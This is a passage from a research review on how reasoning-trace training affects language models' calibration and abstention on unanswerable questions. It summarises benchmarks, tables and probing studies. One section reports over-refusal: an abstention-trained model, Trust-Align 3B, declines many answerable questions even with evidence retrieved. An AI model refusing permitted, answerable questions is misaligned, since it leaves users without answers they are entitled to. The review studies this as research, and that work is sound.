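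### Twenty datasets of questions to decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this prediction. It has more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets, including both questions that call for abstention and questions that don't. The reasons to abstain fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear.

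Sixteen of the datasets are general, and the other four cover mathematics and science, where reasoning models should be at their best. One of the four, UMWP, is an existing set of unanswerable word problems. Kirichenko and colleagues made the other three from GSM8K, the science benchmark GPQA and the mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They kept each original question and added a copy without the text before its final sentence. Some of the copies are barely intelligible. One GPQA item became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four options about parts of a cell.

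Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether each response was an abstention, which could include a request for clarification, a clear caveat or a correction of a false premise. Its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The judge's prompt included the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain. This may have biased the verdicts towards that label and made every model look better, but the prompt included it for both models in each comparison.

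Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, so a model that declined everything would have perfect recall and poor precision. Two of the models tested, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, learned to reason from traces alone. Each was trained from its instruct sibling, the ordinary instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek made the first from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the second was made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives averages over all the datasets, with some other models for comparison.

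| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Tülu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Tülu 3 70B after preference training | 0.79 | 0.67 |
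| Tülu 3 70B after reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Recall fell by 20 points in the Llama pair and 28 in the Qwen pair, while accuracy rose in both. (The abstract's "24%" is the average of the two falls in points; the relative loss is about a third.) Recall also fell on the mathematics and science sets taken alone. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also lower for the trace-trained models, so any gain in precision was too small to offset the lost abstentions.

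The loss matters for calibration because any specific answer to an unanswerable question is wrong. Suppose a fifth of a user's questions are unanswerable, and a model attempts all the others, gets 80% of them right, and gives every answer 80% confidence. With the recall of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, about 74% of its answers would be right, an overconfidence gap of 6 points. With the recall of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the gap would be nearly 10 points. In both cases, the model would appear perfectly calibrated on a test with only answerable questions.

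The set-up may exaggerate the effect. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think, then forced a final answer. For s1.1, they introduced it with the words "Final Answer:", which encourages an answer. One question asks how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving but omits the ladder's length. In its trace, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing and tried out several values, then chose one of the options after the cue.

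### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

If the habit of reaching an answer causes the harm, more reasoning might make it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With higher limits, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall fell on UMWP and did not improve on the GSM8K questions. R1-Distill-Llama-70B also became more accurate and less likely to abstain on the GPQA and MMLU questions. On UMWP and GSM8K, it often stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so raising the limit changed little.

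OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend across its reasoning-effort settings. Its recall on the GPQA questions was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it barely changed on the GSM8K and MMLU questions. Its overall recall was 0.66, the same as that of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning but has not published the full training method, so the result shows only that a strong reasoning model can keep a normal rate of abstention.

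The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to isolate in the Tülu 3 models, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Kirichenko and colleagues stress that it reduced abstention, but the average loss was one point at 70 billion parameters and two points at 8 billion (from 0.53 to 0.51). The two models trained on traces lost at least ten times as much. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the models, the questions and the amount of training all differed, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning causes most of the harm and imitation causes none.

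Tülu's results on questions with missing context support the missing-examples argument more directly. Abstention on these questions fell below the base model's level, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the data contained few prompts with missing context. If so, supervised training can weaken this kind of abstention even without long reasoning traces, when few examples call for it.

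### Problems with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied missing information more closely. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), and made 300 mismatched problems by swapping questions between simple word problems in SVAMP. They also removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and a premise from each of 58 harder MATH problems. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table gives the percentage of responses that did so.

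| Model | Formulas | Swapped questions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 | 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 3.8 |

The first two rows are the same pair that Yoon and colleagues compared on stated confidence, where R1-Distill-Qwen was mostly the better calibrated. Here it abstained on 24.6% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, against 44.0% for the other model. This is the best single piece of evidence that trace training can improve calibration on answerable questions and still do harm elsewhere. Abstaining less often also had very little benefit on the intact GSM8K problems, because the other model declined only 0.5% of them, compared with 0.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen.

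The evidence is thinner on the other sets. The pair differs by one question on the formulas and by about five on the MATH problems. The large falls for s1.1 on the formulas and swapped questions are more convincing. Its traces averaged about 5,000 tokens on the incomplete GSM8K problems, so its failure to abstain there can't be due to a 4,000-token limit like the one in AbstentionBench.

On all four sets, R1-Distill-Qwen's abstention rate is between those of its sibling and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The student may therefore have inherited a tendency not to abstain that the teacher acquired in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues favour this explanation, and suggest that rewarding correct answers without adequately limiting length trained the teacher to keep exploring, which distillation then passed on. But o1 abstained on 55.7% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, more than any of the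 five non-reasoning models they tested, so reinforcement learning need not have this effect.

To show that the habit can spread, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. On GSM8K problems, the tuned model wrote longer responses and abstained less often when a premise was missing. Just 50 examples had this effect, even though they contained formulas and the test used word problems.

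However, these examples differ from filtered traces because the formulas have no correct answer, and a correctness filter would have rejected any answer to them. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so most of the 50 responses presumably showed a model failing to abstain when it should have. The experiment establishes that bad examples can teach a student not to abstain. Testing whether a lack of good examples is enough to do the same would take a second run on 50 traces for answerable problems.

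### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Most of the evidence suggests that a student model that fails to abstain detects that something is wrong with the question but answers anyway. Fan and colleagues split traces into steps and had GPT-4o mark the steps that expressed doubt about whether the problem could be solved. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, 83.3% of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces contained such a step, and the first appeared at about the fourth step on average. All of s1.1's traces contained one, typically by the second step. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen abstained on 24.6% of these problems and s1.1 on 16.0%.

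The expressed uncertainty is at least partly a response to the missing premise. R1-Distill-Qwen used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" 38.4 times per response when a premise was missing and 0.4 times when the problem was intact. The responses to problems with a missing premise were more than four times as long, but these words were still about twenty times as frequent after adjusting for length. Kirichenko and colleagues also found more expressions of uncertainty in the traces than in the final answers. When their judge was given the traces too, recall rose but precision fell, particularly for s1.1, whose traces often include second-guessing on answerable questions as well.

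Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the same knowledge inside the models. They tested three R1 distillations of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information or adding impossible conditions. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. In the main comparison, the distilled models gave that reply on 16.9% to 37.0% of these problems, and the Qwen3 models on 47.2% and 54.2%.

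Liu and colleagues distinguish failures that invent the missing details from those that go over the problem repeatedly until they reach a limit of 10,000 tokens. The second kind fails to abstain but doesn't express unwarranted confidence in an answer. When the researchers interrupted such traces at the word "wait" and asked for an answer at once, the models could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases. The researchers also asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave a correct reason, though the question had already revealed that something was wrong.

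Their probes avoid this difficulty. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, in this case the attention output at one layer. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, sampling 1,000 token positions from each trace. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the trace went on and, for most models, exceeded 80% by the end.

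A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, or clues left by how the problems were edited. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested an intervention, steering the model towards abstaining when the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention rose from 21.1% to 73.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Steering didn't change the weights, so much of what the model needed to abstain had survived training. All five models were reasoning models, so the experiment can't show whether their non-reasoning counterparts had a stronger signal.

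*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their instruct siblings. The test used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are GSM8K problems with one variable removed. Overall, the instruct models did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models did better at answering. On unanswerable questions, about the first quarter of a reasoning model's trace, at most, was enough to identify the missing information. The models then kept writing, even though the prompt told them to stop as soon as they found a gap. The prompt had also warned them that information might be missing, which makes the early detection less surprising.

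Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning fine-tuning. Their main statistic is the gap between success at answering and success at abstaining, which also widens when a model gets better at answering. The six models also had different kinds of training. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the clear case of distillation among them, so the six-model average can't isolate the effect of traces.

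They also tested people on 24 of the questions. The 83 participants whose data they kept recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the participants. The setup favoured the participants, who had seen examples and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything.

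### Is the instruct sibling a fair baseline?

Developers train instruct models to handle requests that the models should not simply fulfil. The Tülu training data include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of such requests that also supplies some of AbstentionBench's test questions. An instruct sibling is therefore a demanding baseline, and a student that abstains less than its sibling may only have lost a behaviour that earlier training added.

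The few base models in AbstentionBench fit this reply. Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 0.49 before instruction tuning and 0.64 after it, and the 8B model went from 0.44 to 0.66. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, at 0.46, is close to the 70B base model. On this reading, trace training mostly undid the gain from instruction tuning. Base models are hard to score, however, because they may ramble instead of answering, and these two answered only about half of the answerable questions correctly. Whatever the cause, someone who chooses the reasoning model over its instruction-tuned counterpart still gets lower recall.

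The reply is also weaker for questions with missing information than for other kinds of question, because the Tülu models were worse than their base at abstaining on them after post-training.

### Abstention is also a decision

Another reply is that abstention depends on what a model does with its confidence, as well as on the confidence itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right should answer when

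p − λ(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > λ / (1 + λ).

Whether a model should abstain depends on p, its probability that its answer is correct, and λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. When λ is 1, the model should abstain if p is below 50%, and when λ is 0, it should always answer. A student trained on filtered traces could have exactly the same p as one trained on unfiltered traces but abstain less, because training had taught it to act as though λ were close to zero.

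The probes and the early doubts in the traces fit this explanation, and so does the effect of instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both standard and reasoning models, without much loss of precision. They doubt that a prompt repairs the underlying reasoning about uncertainty, and the invented ladder lengths support that doubt. A more direct test would elicit a percentage confidence from the student and its sibling for each answer to an unanswerable question. If the student answered with 5% confidence, its policy would have changed but its calibration would be intact, whereas 90% would mean the harm extended to its confidence.

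*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that reasoning can reduce correct abstention even when the weights stay fixed. Its 300 unanswerable questions come from pages added to a Minecraft wiki after March 2025, and its 700 answerable ones come from older pages. To abstain correctly, a model had to admit that it lacked the knowledge. Claiming that an unfamiliar item doesn't exist counted as a failure, because the model couldn't know that. In the 13 of 27 models that let users switch thinking on or off, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points when the models had no access to the older pages. The drop was significant in eight models, and no model improved significantly.

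More than half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed, and counting these denials as abstentions changes the measured effect of thinking. With retrieved pages in the prompt, thinking raised abstention by 11.6 points in the Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the others, so the average effect was close to zero. Comparisons between a reasoning model and its sibling therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of writing a trace before answering, and the effect of the trace varies with the information available.

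### The price of restoring abstention

A model can achieve a high abstention rate on unanswerable questions by declining too often. Thakur and colleagues tested three models whose developers had trained them to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions when it had retrieved pages to consult, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Given the benchmark's mix of questions, about 60% of its abstentions were on answerable ones. The retriever had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing evidence explains few of these refusals. All three models abstained more but answered fewer questions correctly, which put them on or near the best trade-off that the other models had already reached.

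The loss of accuracy on answerable questions can be much smaller. Tsvilodub and colleagues continued training four reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Their reward gave credit for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and subtracted a penalty for the share of the trace written after the first mention of missing information. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

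A simpler reward for correctness alone, with the same mixture of questions, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02. Fan and colleagues suspect that rewards for correctness teach models to keep going, but this reward also counted abstention as the correct response to an unanswerable question, and the models learned to abstain more. The missing-examples argument would predict this result, although no one in these studies made the corresponding change to a set of filtered traces.

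## The case that a model has no single confidence to calibrate

Researchers use "confidence" to mean token probabilities, stated percentages, the tone of a reasoning trace, or the stability of answers under repeated sampling. One view is that trace training can raise one of these and lower another. If so, we can't say whether it makes a model overconfident without specifying which signal we mean.

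The main evidence comes from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues at Yale, 2026), which studied faithful calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is by some internal measure. Faithful calibration doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that says "probably" and is internally 70% sure counts as faithful even if it is right only 20% of the time.

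### Four scores for one trace

Gani and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and gave each step four scores between 0 and 1. The first is decisiveness, or how assertive the wording sounds. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated it using a prompt with scored examples, in which a sentence with "probably" had 0.689 and "The answer is 100" had 1.0. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for short answers containing hedges and at 0.63 for longer texts.

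The other three scores estimate internal confidence. The token score, from a method called DeepConf, uses the probabilities P₁ to P₅ of the five most likely next tokens at each position:

C = −(log P₁ + … + log P₅) / (5 × 8), capped at 1.

Gani and colleagues chose the 8 to fit the range of values in preliminary runs. The score depends mostly on how unlikely the runners-up to the top token are, and it is not the probability of the token the model wrote. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the next four have 0.25% each, the score is about 0.60. If the top token has 99.99% and the next four share the rest equally, the score reaches the cap.

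Despite its name, the hidden-state score is largely another token-probability measure. It uses the model's internal activations to pick out generated tokens that relate strongly to the previous step, averages their probabilities, and blends the average with the score so far (40% new, 60% old).

For the resampling score, the model receives the question and all the earlier steps, then writes ten new continuations. A small judge model checks whether the original step is consistent with each one, and the score is the share of continuations that pass. Because this takes a lot of compute, Gani and colleagues applied it to at most 20 steps per trace.

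With D for decisiveness and C for any one of the internal scores, the faithfulness of a step is

F = 1 − |D − C|.

To score a whole dataset, Gani and colleagues sorted the traces by internal confidence into equal-sized groups, averaged F within each group, and weighted each group by the width of the confidence range it covered. Reasoning models mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.78, which Gani and colleagues call moderate.

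Such a score is hard to judge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence on an older version of the metric, which covers the full range of confidence from 0 to 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7 on that version. But 0.5 is the score of a model that always sounds certain, and one that always sounds half certain would score 0.75, although its wording would carry no information about its confidence. The new version covers only the range of confidence that a model shows, which can raise the score for a constant tone further. If internal confidence runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and decisiveness is always 0.8, the score is 0.9.

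### The same models after training on traces

Gani and colleagues used AIME and SuperGPQA to compare two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reasoning versions built on the same backbones. Other researchers had built the reasoning versions by fine-tuning on SYNTHETIC-1, a set of traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives the instruction-tuned model's value first, then the trace-trained model's.

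| Model and test | Decisiveness | Hidden-state score | Token score | Faithfulness to hidden-state score | Faithfulness to token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 | 0.781 → 0.664 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 | 0.900 → 0.767 |
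| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

The models trained on traces sound much less sure, but their internal confidence did not fall to match. On SuperGPQA, Llama's decisiveness fell by 0.34 while both of its internal scores rose by about 0.05. Qwen's token score fell by 0.09, but its decisiveness fell by more than four times as much. The traces contained more hesitation, self-questioning and correction, and Gani and colleagues conclude that training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful to their internal confidence.

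It isn't clear whether these traces were filtered. Gani and colleagues describe SYNTHETIC-1 as a corpus of two million traces and don't say whether anyone had removed those with wrong answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the set at 894,000 samples. The smaller set might be a filtered subset or a different release. The result is therefore evidence about trace distillation, but I can't attribute it to filtering.

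The scores also cover different kinds of text. Where a model wrote its reasoning in a separate block, Gani and colleagues scored only that block; otherwise they scored the whole output. This means the instruction-tuned models' finished explanations, with a median length of 800 to 1,300 tokens, are compared with thousands of tokens of reasoning. Hedging partway through that reasoning may reflect exploration rather than doubt about the answer. One of the rated examples in the judge's prompt is a pair of questions with a score of 0.011, so a step containing "Is that right?" probably scores close to zero even if the model is only running a routine check. If nine of a trace's ten steps are exploratory and score 0.4, and the last states the answer and scores 1.0, the trace averages 0.46, almost exactly Llama's figure on SuperGPQA. Scoring only the final response would show how much of the fall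 carries over to the answer.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the divisor of 8 in the token score. If the divisor were 10, every token score would shrink by a fifth, ignoring the cap, and Llama's on SuperGPQA would be 0.591 before trace training and 0.630 after. Trace training would then narrow the gap between average decisiveness and average token score from 0.21 to 0.17, whereas with the published scores the gap widens from 0.07 to 0.32. The same reversal occurs in the other three rows. The hidden-state score has no hand-set divisor and also shows a loss of faithfulness, but its units are also a problem. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, so an average token probability of 0.9 doesn't mean the model is 90% sure of its argument.

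This objection does not affect the directions of change. Whichever divisor is used, the wording became less decisive in all four rows, the token score rose for Llama and fell for Qwen, and the hidden-state score hardly changed.

Lower faithfulness may even have accompanied better calibration. Gani and colleagues report no accuracy for these four models, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger relative, answered fewer than half of the SuperGPQA questions correctly in tests by Yoon and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model with a decisiveness of 0.959 was therefore almost certainly overconfident, and 0.584 is probably closer to its actual accuracy. Its faithfulness score was high because its answers sounded certain and its internal scores were also high. The trace-trained model in Yoon and colleagues' comparison was also less confident than its sibling, and better calibrated. Both papers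 find the same change in expressed confidence, but Gani and colleagues compare it with the model's internal scores, while Yoon and colleagues compare it with accuracy.

### The student, its teacher and its reasoning sibling

The comparison model matters as much as the signal. Gani and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the Qwen3-8B base model on traces from R1. On SuperGPQA and on HLE, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, it was more decisive and had higher token scores but was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1. It got 6.3% of the HLE questions right, with an average decisiveness of 0.680.

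This fits the selection argument, but the problem hardly shows in the faithfulness metric, because a model can sound too sure and have token scores that are too high, and still be faithful. The student's faithfulness score was 0.766 on SuperGPQA, against 0.769 for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.785 on HLE, against 0.736. The comparison is also rough, because the two models differ greatly in size and Gani and colleagues ran the larger one in a compressed form. They also name the May 2025 version of R1 as the student's teacher but describe the model they tested only as DeepSeek-R1.

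They then compared the student with Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Qwen's developers built on the same base. The student sounded surer than Qwen3-8B but had lower token scores. Qwen3-8B combined very high token scores with hesitant wording, so the student was much more faithful, at 0.785 against 0.546 on HLE and 0.793 against 0.586 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

The model trained on R1's traces thus uses less decisive wording than an instruction-tuned model, but more decisive wording than another reasoning model. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, since both models had reasoning training and their recipes differed in more than one way.

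### How far the estimates disagree

The next table gives the distilled 8B model's averages on all five of Gani and colleagues' datasets. MuSR consists of puzzles set in short stories.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden-state score | Token score | Resampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| LegalBench | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
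| MuSR | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.612 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.404 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.843 | 0.663 |
| HLE | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |

It is doubtful that each score can be read as a probability of being right. Accuracy ranges from 6% to 76% across the datasets, while the hidden-state score stays between 0.70 and 0.76, so that score probably measures how predictable the steps are, not how likely the final answer is to be right. If we do read the scores as probabilities, the model is overconfident on MuSR by three of them and underconfident by the resampling score. On HLE, all four exceed accuracy by more than 0.5, so the model is overconfident whichever score we use.

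Which model scores higher also depends on the estimator. QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had higher average scores than the distilled model for hidden states (0.813 against 0.730) and resampling (0.760 against 0.682). Its token score (0.694 against 0.766) and decisiveness were lower.

Gani and colleagues used rank correlations to measure how closely each estimate followed the decisiveness of the wording. For whole traces, the correlation was 0.631 for the token score and 0.104 for the resampling score. For single steps, it was 0.445 for the token score, 0.210 for the hidden-state score and 0.163 for the resampling score. Estimates that relate so differently to the same wording can't be interchangeable, although these figures don't directly measure how well the three agree with each other. The direction of the mismatch also depends on the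 estimate. Across all examples, the hidden-state score was above decisiveness 65% of the time and below it 27% of the time, which suggests that the models understate their confidence. The resampling score was above and below decisiveness almost equally often.

In one LegalBench trace, QwQ-32B correctly judged that a sentence did not overrule an earlier decision. Its language was moderately hedged, with a decisiveness of 0.565. The trace had a token score of 0.676, a hidden-state score of 0.726 and a resampling score of 0.880, so its faithfulness ranged from 0.615 to 0.870 depending on the score used.

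On a MuSR puzzle about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B reached the wrong answer in three steps, with a resampling score of 1.000. The distilled model took 147 steps, answered correctly and scored 0.535. A short mistake can be easier to reproduce than a long and winding correct argument. (Stability of single steps is a different thing from agreement among complete answers, which this experiment did not test.)

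Prompting also affected the signals differently. A prompt that asked the distilled model for honest hedges and told it that it had precise awareness of its own uncertainty raised its AIME accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2%. Its token score fell from 0.909 to 0.855, its decisiveness rose slightly, and its faithfulness changed by no more than about 0.01 on all three estimates.

### Poor instruments or separate signals?

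Disagreement among estimates doesn't prove that a model lacks a single underlying confidence, because poor measures of a single confidence would also disagree. However, some evidence from models' internals suggests separate signals. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used linear probes and steering on three open-weight models and four datasets. They found that the models encoded calibration and stated confidence along directions at right angles. Training could then change the confidence a model reports without changing its internal information about whether it is right. They did not study trace training, so their result shows that such a split is possible but not that filtered traces cause it.

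Another approach is to compare how well different signals predict correctness. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters, without changing the models. The traces covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. For stated confidence, they used Yoon and colleagues' ten phrases. For the other signals, they trained small classifiers to predict whether the answer was right. The table shows averages over models and test sets for four of their methods. The token and hidden-state rows use the same type of classifier.

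| Signal | ECE | AUROC | Share of wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 14% |
| Token statistics | 0.178 | 0.639 | 42% |
| Hidden states | 0.165 | 0.653 | 45% |
| Text of the trace | 0.160 | 0.672 | 29% |

Stated confidence did worst, but the comparison is uneven. The classifiers were trained on 10,000 questions with known answers, while the stated confidences had no such correction. The differences in AUROC are also small, and the order changes with the subject. On MATH, token statistics had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.694 against 0.632), but on LegalBench stated confidence did slightly better (0.604 against 0.581).

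The last row is the most relevant to faithful calibration. A small text encoder that read only the question and the trace, without the model's probabilities or activations, separated right from wrong answers at least as well as the internal signals did. If the words of a trace carry that much information about correctness, it is hard to justify treating the token score as the model's real confidence and the wording as a distortion of it. But the encoder could use the content of the argument as well as its tone, so its result doesn't show that hedging in particular indicates whether an answer is correct.

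Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not compare any of the six models with its base model, its instruct sibling or its teacher. Their benchmark therefore shows that the signals differ in reasoning models, but not how distillation affected those signals.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a further reason not to take token probabilities as the standard. It tested four larger reasoning models, including Kimi K2 Think and GPT-Oss-120B. In four of seven combinations of model and benchmark, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than a score based on answer-token probability. The paper treats the token score as only a partial reference for such models because their uncertainty is spread over the whole trace, not just the answer. The near-certain decision tokens that Yaldiz and colleagues found are consistent with this. But stated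 confidence is also a flawed standard, because it followed the model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

Calibration can still be measured for a particular use. A retrieval threshold like the one Xie and colleagues used relies on one number, which a developer can check against accuracy. A person who reads the trace relies on its wording instead. After training on SYNTHETIC-1, Llama's SuperGPQA answers would probably clear a fixed threshold on the token score more often, but someone reading its traces would see more doubt.

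## What do token probabilities show when only the training method varies?

Comparisons between published models rarely isolate the effect of trace training, because the models usually also differ in data, size or earlier training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It varies the training method while using one model and one set of mathematics problems. It tests whether token probabilities can help predict which problems the model will solve, abandon bad solutions midway, and choose among finished solutions. After training on correct traces, the probabilities were useful for abandoning bad solutions, but they were of little use for predicting success and worse than a plain vote for choosing among finished solutions.

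### One starting model, three kinds of training

Li and colleagues started all their models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the trace-trained model for two epochs on long solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, keeping only those with a correct final answer. They trained a second model using GRPO with a binary reward for correctness, and a third using on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The teacher had no reference solution, unlike the teachers that Zhang and colleagues blamed for overconfidence.

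The confidence score is Gani and colleagues' token score, but with 20 tokens instead of five and without the divisor of 8 or the cap. It depends mostly on the less likely tokens among the 20, so it can be high even when no single token is clearly the most likely. If the top token has a probability of 90% and the next 19 share the rest equally, the score is about 5. If two tokens have almost 50% each and the next 18 share 0.01%, the score is about 11.

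Such a score can't be compared with accuracy, so it can't show overconfidence. The results below measure discrimination, meaning whether right answers tend to get higher scores, so doubling every score would not change them.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AIME 2025 (30), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH500 (500). The AUROC column is for predicting, before the model does any reasoning, which problems it will solve. The other columns give accuracy when the final answer comes from a vote of all 256 traces, a vote of the 10% with the highest mean scores, or the single highest-scoring trace.

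| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all traces | Vote of top tenth | Top trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| Trained on correct traces | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

### Before the first token

Li and colleagues predicted success in advance using the score for the first token of the response, computed with only the prompt as input. They counted a problem as solved if the model's most common answer was right. It is a little surprising that this score predicts anything, because solutions often open with a stock word such as "Okay" or "To".

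Trace training lowered the average AUROC from 0.594 to 0.526, but about three quarters of that drop comes from AIME 2025, where AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.520. The starting model solved only five or six of those 30 problems, so its 0.729 depends on how it ranked a handful of questions. On MATH500, AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.580, a drop about the size of the sampling error. The safest reading is that the score predicted success poorly before trace training and no better afterwards.

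The other two methods had clearer effects. On MATH500, on-policy distillation raised the AUROC to 0.734 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.255. An AUROC of 0.255 means the score ranked problems in the wrong order fairly consistently, and reversing it would give 0.745, slightly better than on-policy distillation. The first token therefore still carried information about difficulty, although Li and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learned model as less able to assess it. Anyone who used the score in the normal direction would have sent the wrong problems for extra help.

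### Abandoning weak traces

While the model reasoned, Li and colleagues averaged the score over a sliding window about a tenth as long as a typical trace. They stopped any trace whose average fell below a threshold and left it out of the results. They set the threshold separately for each problem, using 32 trial traces, and raised it to test the effect of keeping fewer tokens.

With 30% of the tokens, the trace-trained model's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% on AIME 2024, from 15.1% to 23.7% on AIME 2025, and from 68.5% to 73.2% on MATH500. These figures appear to be averages over single traces, since voting among the same model's traces gave 33.3% accuracy on AIME 2024.

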